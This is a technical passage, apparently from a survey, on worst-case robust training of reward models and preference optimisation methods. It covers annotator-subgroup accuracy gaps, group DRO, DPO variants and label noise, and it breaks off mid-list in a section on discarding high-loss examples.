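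The meaning of $\alpha$ also depends on whether the modeller reweights comparisons or annotators. If 10 of 100 annotators supply six comparisons each and the other 90 supply 26 each, the ten supply 2.5% of the comparisons. To cover them, a modeller who reweights comparisons would need $\alpha=0.025$, while one who reweights annotators could use $\alpha=0.1$.

Reweighting annotators has a drawback, because each person's average error may be very noisy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the median annotator completed six conversations in PRISM and 26 in the newer Community Alignment dataset. Suppose each conversation gives one comparison and the model is wrong on 35% of comparisons for every annotator. The worst tenth of annotators would appear to have an error rate of 71% with six comparisons each, or 52% with 26. DRO would then give these annotators extra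 weight even though the model serves them as well as anyone else.

Annotators may also disagree. If 90% of them prefer response A to response B and 10% prefer B, average-loss training gives A a 0.9 probability of winning. The loss is 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. DRO over annotators at $\alpha=0.1$ gives the responses equal scores, so both groups have a loss of 0.69 and the model predicts neither group's choice. No reweighting can make a single score for each response match both groups' preferences. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt, which lets the model learn a different ranking for each group.

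### How many independent comparisons are there?

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information clustered data contain. If $N$ comparisons come in clusters of $m$, and the errors within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model had about 33,000 training prompts. If each had nine ranked responses, they would give 1.19 million pairs. At a correlation of 0.5, these would be worth about 64,000 independent comparisons, and at a correlation of 1 they would be worth 33,000, one for each prompt.

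The relevant number may be even smaller for predicting the preferences of new annotators, because about 40 contractors supplied all of InstructGPT's labels. To test how well their reward models generalised to new people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for labellers in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for those whose comparisons were in the training data.

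A random split of comparisons can hide such a drop and can also leak test answers into the training data. If a labeller ranked A above B and B above C, and both pairs are in the training data, they imply the order of A and C in the test data. Splitting by prompt keeps each ranking entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Splitting by annotator does the same with each person's comparisons, so the model isn't tested on people whose habits it learned in training. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by the customer who submitted the prompt, while Raj split PRISM by participant.

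In Raj's test set, 278 people supplied 5,402 pairs, and the reward model predicted 64.00% of them correctly. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.3 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same person's pairs would reduce the effective sample to about 1,900 pairs and widen the margin to 2.2 points.

The effect on a worst-case guarantee is larger. For errors between 0 and 1, with $\alpha=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the held-out bound on CVaR has a margin of 0.17 with 5,402 independent comparisons. With 278 independent annotators, the margin is 0.73, which is too wide to be useful.

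Splitting by annotator still leaves the same prompts in both the training and test sets if several people judged them. In the example with ten annotators and ten prompts, a modeller who wants only new annotators and new prompts in the test set could train on five of each and test on the others. This uses 25 comparisons for training and 25 for testing, and discards the other 50.

These splits have a different purpose from Hu and Chen's sample splitting, which supplies fixed references. A prompt's loss doesn't need such references because it doesn't depend on other prompts. That may be why there appears to be no published reward model trained with sample-splitting DRO. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses a loosely related method, with one part of the preference data used to find a simpler representation and another to measure uncertainty.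 Its theory relies on the split, but the method performed best without it, and the later experiments drop it.

### Which groups do preference datasets record?

Group DRO needs group labels, and most datasets contain more information about the texts than about the people who judged them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, note that little is known about who annotates most preference data. The InstructGPT data are categorised by use, such as brainstorming and summarisation, and are over 96% English. Community Alignment covers several languages, including Hindi and Portuguese, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so developers can study disagreement directly. RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, combines several sources, and some of its labels are based on the assumption that a stronger model's response is better than a weaker model's,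 rather than on human judgement.

PRISM has unusually detailed data on its participants. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) lists their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, race, religion, region and English proficiency, which together define 60 groups.

### How large are the gaps in accuracy?

The clearest comparison concerns dialect. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 RewardBench examples, used fixed rules to translate the prompts and responses into African American Language, and tested 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 were less accurate on the translations, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. On one request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above a response that revealed the PIN, but reversed that ranking after translation.

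Both versions contain the same questions, so harder questions cannot explain the gap. The translation might explain it, since speakers of the African American dialect rated text from one of the translation tools as only moderately natural. Mire and colleagues also scored human-written texts in the two dialects, without prompts. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher in the machine-translated data, but 11 of them scored the African American version higher in the human-written texts, and nine of those differences were significant.

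*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found unstable preferences. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in the African American dialect than to words found only in standard American English, but in complete reasoning problems, the penalty for the dialect depended on the task and the model. These score differences do not show how often a model picks the wrong response. Together, the two studies make it plausible that reward models are less accurate on dialect text, but the size of the loss for real speakers remains uncertain.

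*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy by country on PRISM. It tested an existing reward model from the OpenAssistant project, then trained a separate copy on each country's comparisons.

| Country | Original model | After training on the country's data |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
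| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |

The original model was barely better than chance for Mexican participants, and the gap in accuracy between the highest and lowest countries was 12.4 points. After the extra training, the gap was 6.0 points, although accuracy for South Africa fell.

These gaps are less certain than they look in the table. The reported percentages appear to imply only 366 test pairs for Mexico. If each person supplied about 19 pairs, the average in Raj's data, the Mexican figure comes from roughly 20 people. If seven countries had the same true accuracy and each estimate had a standard error of 3 points, chance alone would produce a gap of about 8 points between the highest and lowest. Participants also held their own conversations, so pairs from some countries may have been harder for any model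 to predict.

Other studies compare scores or opinions instead of accuracy. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares eight groups and reports that, for every model tested, the average reward differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of groups. If the groups' texts answer different prompts, such gaps can appear even when the model orders all pairs of responses correctly, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with different groups' answers to opinion surveys. The match between scores and opinions depended mostly on the model, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order.

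Demographic labels may also miss much of the difference between individuals. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained how PRISM users' rating scales differed. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant link was with gender, which explained only 1.8% of the variation in people's baseline ratings. That result concerns how people use the scale, so country or language could still matter for which responses they prefer.

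## How are reward and preference models trained for the worst case?

Different robust methods for preference data reweight labelled groups, groups inferred from the data, whole comparisons, prompts, or the label that records which response won. Most modify the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which simplifies an older training method.

### The DPO loss

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage. If $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, training maximises

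$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best model is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, if the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards are 2 and 0, the best model at $\beta=1$ gives the first a probability of 0.88.

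Rafael Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around in 2023. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, with the margin

$$m=\beta\log\left[\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)}\Big/\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

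for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Training starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69. If it doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin rises to 1.39 at $\beta=1$ and the loss falls to 0.22. At $\beta=0.1$, the same change gives a margin of 0.14 and a loss of 0.63.

The loss keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, so one recorded choice can push the model towards certainty. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses the squared loss $(m/\beta-1/(2\beta))^2$, which is lowest at $m=1/2$.

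### Labelled groups

Group robust preference optimisation applies group DRO to either loss. With DPO, the objective of Ramesh and colleagues is

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\big[-\log\sigma(m(x_g,y_w,y_l))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$, and $x_g$ is the prompt with a description of the group added. The training step follows group DRO's exponential weight update, but draws comparisons from the pooled data instead of drawing a group first. A group with 5% of the comparisons therefore turns up in one step out of 20. To compensate, the algorithm multiplies the group's loss and gradient by 20 whenever it does turn up.

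These rare, large updates slow convergence. For convex losses, the error in the training objective falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, but the bound on the number of steps grows with the ratio of the whole dataset to the smallest group. With two groups, the bound is ten times as large when the smaller group makes up 5% of the data as when the groups are equal in size. The loss is convex if training changes only the language model's final layer. The result does not cover error on new data.

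Ramesh and colleagues tested the robust method on synthetic data with two groups, 300 comparisons and eight possible responses. They compared it with ordinary training and with inverse-size weighting, which divides each comparison's weight by the size of its group. When the groups differed only in size, at 20% and 80% of the data, the robust method was only slightly better than inverse-size weighting. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weighting was equivalent to ordinary training, and the robust method had a lower worst-group loss.

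A low worst-group loss did not always lead to good choices of response. In a variant where both groups had the same features but different preferences, robust IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO, but the responses it rated best had a larger shortfall in true reward for the worst group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Robust DPO had the smallest shortfall of all the methods in that variant.

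Ramesh and colleagues tested robust IPO on real opinions using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They took 2,539 question-country pairs from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated the most popular answer in a country as the preferred response and another answer, chosen at random, as the rejected one. They then trained Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, using ordinary and robust IPO. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst country, and a smaller gap in loss between countries.

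This experiment does measure the worst group, but imprecisely. China had 309 questions, and a tenth of them, about 31, went into the test set. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on 31 questions is about 8 percentage points. Each group is also a whole country, represented by its most popular answer, so the method does not protect people who hold a minority view within their country.

### Groups without labels

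Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer the groups from the comparisons. They learn a separate reward function for each subpopulation by expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It estimates which subpopulation each piece of feedback came from, given the current reward functions, and then refits the reward functions to match. The language model is then trained to maximise the lowest of the groups' objectives:

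$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when developers use a single reward function for everyone. The bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. It is therefore highest for small groups with unusual preferences. The theorem does not show how much of this loss max-min training recovers, which may be little if groups want opposite answers to the same prompt.

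The groups' preferences do not conflict in their main example, a task based on film reviews. The majority wants positive sentiment and does not care about length, while the minority wants short texts and does not care about sentiment, so a short, positive text suits everyone. RLHF with a single reward produced very positive texts but did not satisfy the minority's preference for short ones. Chakraborty and colleagues report that max-min training did better than existing methods on GPT-2 and on Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters.

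The approach takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models and then a round of reinforcement learning. *MPO* (2025) proposes a way to combine models with different preferences with less compute. It also criticises max-min training as unstable when the objectives compete.

### Highest loss or lowest reward?

Minimising the highest loss and maximising the lowest reward can favour different groups when some people choose less consistently than others. Suppose that members of group A pick their group's favourite response 95% of the time, and members of group B only 60%. No model can have an average loss below 0.20 for A or 0.67 for B. Group robust preference optimisation therefore puts its weight on B, although B's loss cannot fall further. The worst-case loss stays at 0.67 even if the model gives A's favourite a probability of only 0.51. Group DRO had the same problem with hospital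 patients, giving more weight to age groups with higher death rates.

The synthetic tests by Ramesh and colleagues do not cover noisy labels, because the response with the higher reward always won the comparison. One group was harder to learn, but not because of noise.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the less consistently a group chooses one response over another, the smaller the implied difference in reward. The difference is 2.94 for a group that chooses its preferred response 95% of the time and 0.41 for one that does so 60% of the time. Suppose group A prefers response 1, group B prefers response 2, and the model's input doesn't show which group is asking. The table shows how often the model should give response 1 under different objectives, leaving out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For the preference loss, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives the two responses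 equal probability.

| Objective | Probability of response 1 |
|---|---|
| Minimise the highest preference loss | 0.50 |
| Maximise the lowest reward, with each group's two rewards averaging zero | 0.50 |
| Maximise the lowest reward, after adding 1 to both of B's rewards | 0.80 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 0.88 |

The third row is a problem for max-min training. Adding 1 to both of B's rewards does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, so the comparisons cannot show which version is right, but the choice determines which group appears worst off. Developers therefore need a way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

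Regret is the difference between the most reward a group could have got and the reward it gets, so adding an arbitrary constant to all the group's rewards does not change it. In the example, minimising the largest regret favours A, whose preference is stronger. That is reasonable if members of B are nearly indifferent, but unfair if they care a great deal and clicked carelessly. We cannot tell which is true from the comparisons alone.

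*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses regret to protect against errors in the reward model. Regret is how far the language model falls short of the best one under the same change to the rewards, and the method minimises the largest regret over all plausible changes. The algorithm adds a bonus to the reward during training in the style of group relative policy optimisation. The ambiguity set contains different rewards rather than different groups of people.

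Ramesh and colleagues claim that maximising the worst group's reward also leads to their group robust DPO loss, but their proof supports this only if the reward model is already trained to minimise the worst group's loss. Because the prompt names the group, the best model can serve each group separately, and the formula that links its probabilities to the rewards is the same as in ordinary RLHF. Substituting this formula into the average preference loss gives the ordinary DPO loss.

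Group robust preference optimisation is limited for the same reason. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data could minimise every group's loss at once, so ordinary training would also find the best solution for every group. Worst-case training can help when groups compete for shared parameters or when data and training time are limited. Users must also state their group in the prompt to get the response meant for it.

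### When no reward fits the group

A single reward can fail to match people's preferences even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score.

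*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) therefore works with the probabilities that people prefer one response to another, without assuming that these come from a reward. It treats alignment as a game between two models, each of which tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. In the cycle above, choosing each response a third of the time is an equilibrium, because no fixed response beats that mixture more than half the time.

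*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains one model to serve every combination of weights that users might give to several objectives. Training on a fixed distribution of weights can leave the model performing poorly on the harder combinations, so the method trains on the worst-case distribution within a Dirichlet family, a standard set of distributions over weights that sum to one. This protects users whose trade-offs are hard to satisfy, whichever demographic group they belong to.

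### Shifts in whole comparisons

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt, both responses and the preference label as one data point. They minimise the worst-case DPO loss over a set of distributions defined by Wasserstein distance (Wasserstein DPO) or KL divergence (KL DPO), so they need neither labelled nor inferred groups.

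The worst-case weights in a KL set are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on comparison $i$. The KL penalty on pairs gives weights of the same form, but here the radius determines the temperature $\tau$. The radius must be at least $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ for the set to cover every subgroup with at least a tenth of the comparisons. Like CVaR over comparisons, such a set also contains reweightings that match no group of annotators.

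The exact worst-case problems are hard to solve for large models, so Xu and colleagues train with approximations. For their theory, they assume a log-linear model, whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}$ for fixed features $\psi$, and data that vary in every direction of the features. Under these assumptions, the parameter error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The exponent is $-1/4$ because the error in the loss shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ and, near the best parameters, the loss grows at least in proportion to the square of the distance from them.

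*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) proves a faster convergence rate for DRO-REBEL, which replaces the logistic loss with linear regression, matching the difference between two responses' log probabilities to the difference between their rewards. The logistic loss has little curvature at large margins. Its second derivative falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10. Low curvature makes the parameters hard to estimate precisely, which is why earlier bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. For $d$ features and $n$ samples, the squared parameter error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in general, which matches the rate of Xu and colleagues, and of order $d/n$ under more favourable conditions. Halving the parameter error takes four times as much data at the faster rate,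 compared with 16 times at the slower one.

Both papers tested changes in the preferences themselves. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with up to eight billion parameters on preferences from one reward model, then evaluated them on different objectives. They report that both robust methods did better than DPO. The tests of DRO-REBEL included an emotion task, a larger task with several objectives, and transfer to unfamiliar preference data. These experiments measure average performance after a shift, so they do not show how the worst-served people fared.

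### Total variation and the hardest prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation distance to define the ambiguity set for reward models, for the reinforcement learning that follows, and for DPO. Total variation measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst-case weights within a batch and takes a gradient step with them.

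The worst-case weights move weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the single comparison with the highest loss, which may simply have the wrong label. In the first section's example, the five losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, each with a weight of 0.2. With a radius of 0.2, all the weight on the lowest loss moves to the highest, and the weighted average loss rises from 0.6 to 0.98.

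A total-variation set covers every subgroup with a share of at least $\alpha$ only if its radius is at least $1-\alpha$. Covering subgroups of 10% therefore takes a radius of 0.9, and the worst case then puts at least nine tenths of the weight on the largest loss. Smaller radii protect against changes in the mix of users. At a radius of 0.2, the set includes a population where a subgroup's share has risen from 10% to 30%, but not one that consists only of that subgroup.

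Mandal and colleagues state that, for a linear reward model, the training error falls below $\epsilon$ after order $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, with batches of about the same order. The proof relies on a claim that the worst case within a batch of size $n$ falls short of the true worst case by at most order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, but this does not hold for every distribution. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 has a loss of 1, the rest have a loss of 0, and the radius is 0.2. The true worst case is 0.201, but the worst case within a batch of 64 averages only 0.013, because 94% of batches contain no comparison with a loss of 1. If the rare loss has probability $1/n$, the average shortfall stays near 0.07 however large $n$ becomes.

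The reinforcement learning step has a different weakness. The language model generates its own responses in this step, so the method gives more weight to prompts with low rewards. But the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of rewards for each prompt. A prompt can therefore look hard only because the reward model gives all its responses low scores, even if the language model gave the best one. Comparing prompts by regret, the gap between the best possible reward for a prompt and the reward received, would avoid this.

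Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested them on HHH-Alignment and MT Bench. Robust training improved the accuracy of reward models on average, with a marked gain on reasoning tasks. The results support using robust training when prompts change after training, but the test sets do not identify a worst subgroup.

### Uncertain labels

DPO-PRO is the method from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, in which Kim and colleagues let only the label's probability shift. It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer response 1, for example the share of annotators who chose it. The ambiguity set contains every probability $p$ with $(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$, which is a chi-squared limit. If the model favours response 1, the worst case is

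$$\hat p=\max\big\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\},$$

and if it favours response 2, the worst case moves $q$ upwards in the same way. The method needs no search for weights. It puts $\hat p$ into the DPO loss in place of $q$ and takes an ordinary gradient step.

The table shows the effect at $\rho=0.1$ on a model that can set each margin freely.

| Share who prefer response 1 | Worst-case share | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, DPO-PRO |
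|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0 |

When 55% of annotators prefer response 1, the worst case would reverse that preference as soon as the model favoured response 1, so the best margin is zero. Kim and colleagues show that DPO-PRO amounts to DPO with a penalty on confidence, which is strongest when annotators disagree. The penalty makes the model less certain of the majority's choice but never makes it score the minority's choice higher. DPO-PRO also can't distinguish mistakes by the other 45% from a consistent difference in taste.

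If each comparison has only one vote, $q$ is 0 or 1, the set contains only $q$, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the labels 1 and 0 with $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ if developers want robustness in that case.

Kim and colleagues took 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and used a reward model to define the true preference probabilities. They then mixed each probability with that of the opposite preference. With 20% mixing, a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.74 in the training data. They report that DPO-PRO was more robust to noise than DPO and earlier DRO methods, both on Phi-3-mini, a model with about three billion parameters, and on the design of rewards for a public health programme. The experiment tests how well a method recovers a single preference distribution, so there is no minority group on which to measure error.

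### Three kinds of shift at once

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine worst cases over groups, prompts and labels. Each has its own Wasserstein set and its own radius.

The method allows a preference label to be wrong with probability up to $\rho_S$. The worst-case loss is the DPO loss plus $\rho_S m$ if the margin $m$ is positive, and the DPO loss alone otherwise. This loss is smallest at a finite margin, which is 4.6 for $\rho_S=0.01$ and 2.9 for $\rho_S=0.05$. Unlike DPO-PRO, the method changes the loss even when each comparison has only one vote.

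The method changes the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model, and leaves the responses the same. It looks for the small change $\delta$ that maximises the loss minus a penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. If the loss is roughly linear near the original embedding, with gradient $v$, the best change is $v/\gamma$ and the penalised loss rises by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(2\gamma)$.

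The group weights may differ from the training proportions by up to a set limit in total-variation distance. This gives a weaker guarantee than group DRO unless the limit is large. With a limit of 0.2, a group with 5% of the data can receive at most 25% of the weight, so the objective does not necessarily bound that group's loss tightly.

Each training step has three parts:

1. Change each prompt's embedding by several gradient steps that raise its penalised loss, and keep the change within a fixed distance.
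2. Calculate each group's loss on the changed prompts, apply group DRO's exponential update to the weights, and project them back into the allowed set.
3. Update the language model on the weighted loss.

The theory makes the same log-linear assumption as Xu and colleagues. With high probability, the parameter error is of order $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of comparisons in the smallest group. The explicit bound is too loose for most preference datasets. For example, with $\beta=1$, ten features, feature and parameter vectors of length at most one, six groups, a label radius of 0.01 and 1,000 comparisons in the smallest group, the bound on the parameter error at 95% confidence is at least 11. Two parameter vectors of length at most one can never be more than 2 apart. The smallest group would need about 900,000 comparisons for the bound to fall below 2, even assuming ideally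 varied features and ignoring the bound's larger dependence on the number of features. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum for a fixed penalty $\gamma$.

Jian and Yang measured worst-group accuracy on a benchmark they built from texts labelled with emotions. They divided it into six groups by clustering the prompts and responses, then changed the group proportions, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the preferences, or did all three. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters.

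| Method | No shift | Group shift | Combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.1% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| TPO, groups only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| TPO, prompts only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| TPO, labels only | 78.3% | 78.0% | 76.1% |
| TPO, all three | 85.1% | 81.7% | 79.9% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the prompts. Reweighting the groups alone changed worst-group accuracy by less than a point in these three tests, although it targets group differences directly. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it changed worst-group accuracy by −0.2 to 0.8 points across all five tests. The gains on the smaller model may therefore come mainly from general regularisation, which would benefit most groups.

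Wasserstein DPO was less consistent in these tests than Xu and colleagues' own results suggest. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than DPO's in all five tests on the Qwen model, but lower in four of the five on the LLaMA model.

Jian and Yang also trained larger models and tested them on six general tasks, such as following instructions and solving mathematics problems. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, DPO averaged 41.8, while their method averaged 43.0 at the best of three label radii and 42.4 and 42.1 at the other two. More than half of the largest gain came from the instruction-following test. These scores suggest that the method preserves general ability, but they don't measure error by subgroup.

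### Which methods have evidence for the worst group?

Some of the proved rates in the table are in terms of the number of training steps, $T$, and others are in terms of the amount of data, $n$.

| Method | What is reweighted or changed | Ambiguity set | Needs group labels | Proved rate | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group robust preference optimisation | Groups | All mixtures of groups | Yes | Training error, $T^{-1/2}$ | Gemma-2B |
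| MaxMin-RLHF | Inferred groups | All mixtures of inferred groups | No | Lower bound for a single reward | Tulu2-7B |
| Wasserstein and KL DPO | Whole comparisons | Wasserstein or KL | No | Parameter error, $n^{-1/4}$ | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
| Total-variation RLHF and DPO | Comparisons, or prompts in reinforcement learning | Total variation | No | Training error, $T^{-1/2}$, with the gap described above | Mistral-7B |
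| DRO-REBEL | Whole comparisons | Depends on the version | No | Parameter error, $n^{-1/4}$, or $n^{-1/2}$ in favourable cases | – |
| DPO-PRO | The label of each comparison | Chi-squared | No | Exact gradient, no rate | Phi-3-mini (3B) |
| TPO | Groups, prompt embeddings and labels | Wasserstein at each level | Yes, or clusters | Parameter error, $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$ | LLaMA-3.1-8B (1B for worst-group accuracy) |

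Of these methods, only group robust preference optimisation and TPO have test results for the worst of more than two groups, and TPO's groups are clusters of text, not people. MaxMin-RLHF has results for a minority with known preferences. The remaining results are averages under distribution shift, and an average can improve while some subgroup does worse.

Inverse-size weighting is a simple alternative to worst-case training, since it only requires counting the comparisons in each group. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, it achieved most of group DRO's gain on the Waterbirds photographs but none of it on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. Among the preference experiments, only the synthetic tests by Ramesh and colleagues included it. Jian and Yang compared TPO with other robust losses, so their results do not establish whether inverse-size weighting would have worked as well.

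Rebalancing the opinion data by size might have favoured the wrong countries. Groups 2 and 5 had the lowest accuracy before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, these are Egypt, with 570 questions, and Japan, which has the most at 712. Weighting countries by inverse size would have shifted training towards China and India. The robust method instead raised the weights of groups 2 and 5 because their losses were high.

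## How can a hard minority be told apart from mislabelled data?

DRO gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss, whatever the cause. The loss may be high because the model has not learned what a minority of annotators prefer, or because somebody recorded the wrong response as the winner. The extra weight helps that minority in the first case but trains the model on an error in the second.

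Suppose a batch contains 16 comparisons, 15 with a loss of 0.2 and a mislabelled one with a loss of 2.0. Average-loss training gives the mislabelled comparison a weight of 1/16, or 6%. CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ caps each weight at $1/(0.1\times16)$, so the mislabelled comparison gets 62.5% of the weight. The logistic loss is also steeper at high values, since its slope with respect to the margin has size $1-e^{-\ell}$, which is 0.86 at a loss of 2.0 and 0.18 at 0.2. The mislabelled comparison accounts for 24% of the total gradient magnitude across the margins in ordinary training and 89% under CVaR. Larger batches do not help if wrong labels are common. If 5% of labels are wrong and have the highest losses, they receive half the weight at $\alpha=0.1$ in a dataset of any size.

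Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed on the COMPAS data that label noise can harm DRO. CVaR and chi-squared DRO were unstable and less accurate than ordinary training when trained on all 5,049 training records. The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. Both DRO methods did well when trained on the remaining records. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods got much worse. Removing a fifth of the data by loss could also remove members of a small, hard subgroup. The test would not reveal this, because it measured accuracy only for broad groups defined by race or sex.

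### How much disagreement is error?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair, and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures leave out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference.

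The researchers also read samples of the divided pairs to find out why people disagreed. The most common cause was response length (38% of divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2). Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% and 24%. A pair could have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. But a plausible reason for disagreeing does not show that each person would make the same choice again.

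*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this directly by asking ten people to repeat their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people have stable preferences but choose the wrong response with a fixed probability, an error rate of 20% would produce this result, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the error rate is at least as wide as 12% to 31%.

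Even an error rate of 12% would make four people with identical preferences split on about 40% of pairs. Random error alone could therefore produce at least as much disagreement as there is in MultiPref, although this calculation ignores ties and the two studies used different tasks. Errors may also be more common when preferences are slight. People repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons where their first preference was slight (59%) and in 34 of the other 46 (74%), but this difference could be due to chance.

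Other recent measurements show substantial disagreement. In *TaP* (2025), pairs of human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while language models agreed with each other on over 90%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) re-annotated comparisons that people had already checked. Its best procedure, which combined language models with human curation, matched the original labels on 93% of objective comparisons but only 84% of subjective ones.

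Consistent disagreement between groups is harder to measure. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the two groups and reports large disagreement on individual items. With only two votes from each group, random error would also make the groups differ on many items. A test for a consistent difference therefore has to compare disagreement between the groups with disagreement within each one.

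### Discarding the highest losses

DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, assumes that the very highest losses come from bad data. Each training step has four parts:

1. Calculate the loss of every example in the batch and sort the examples by loss.
2. Discard the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Find the best threshold $\eta$ for CVaR or chi-squared DRO on the remaining examples.
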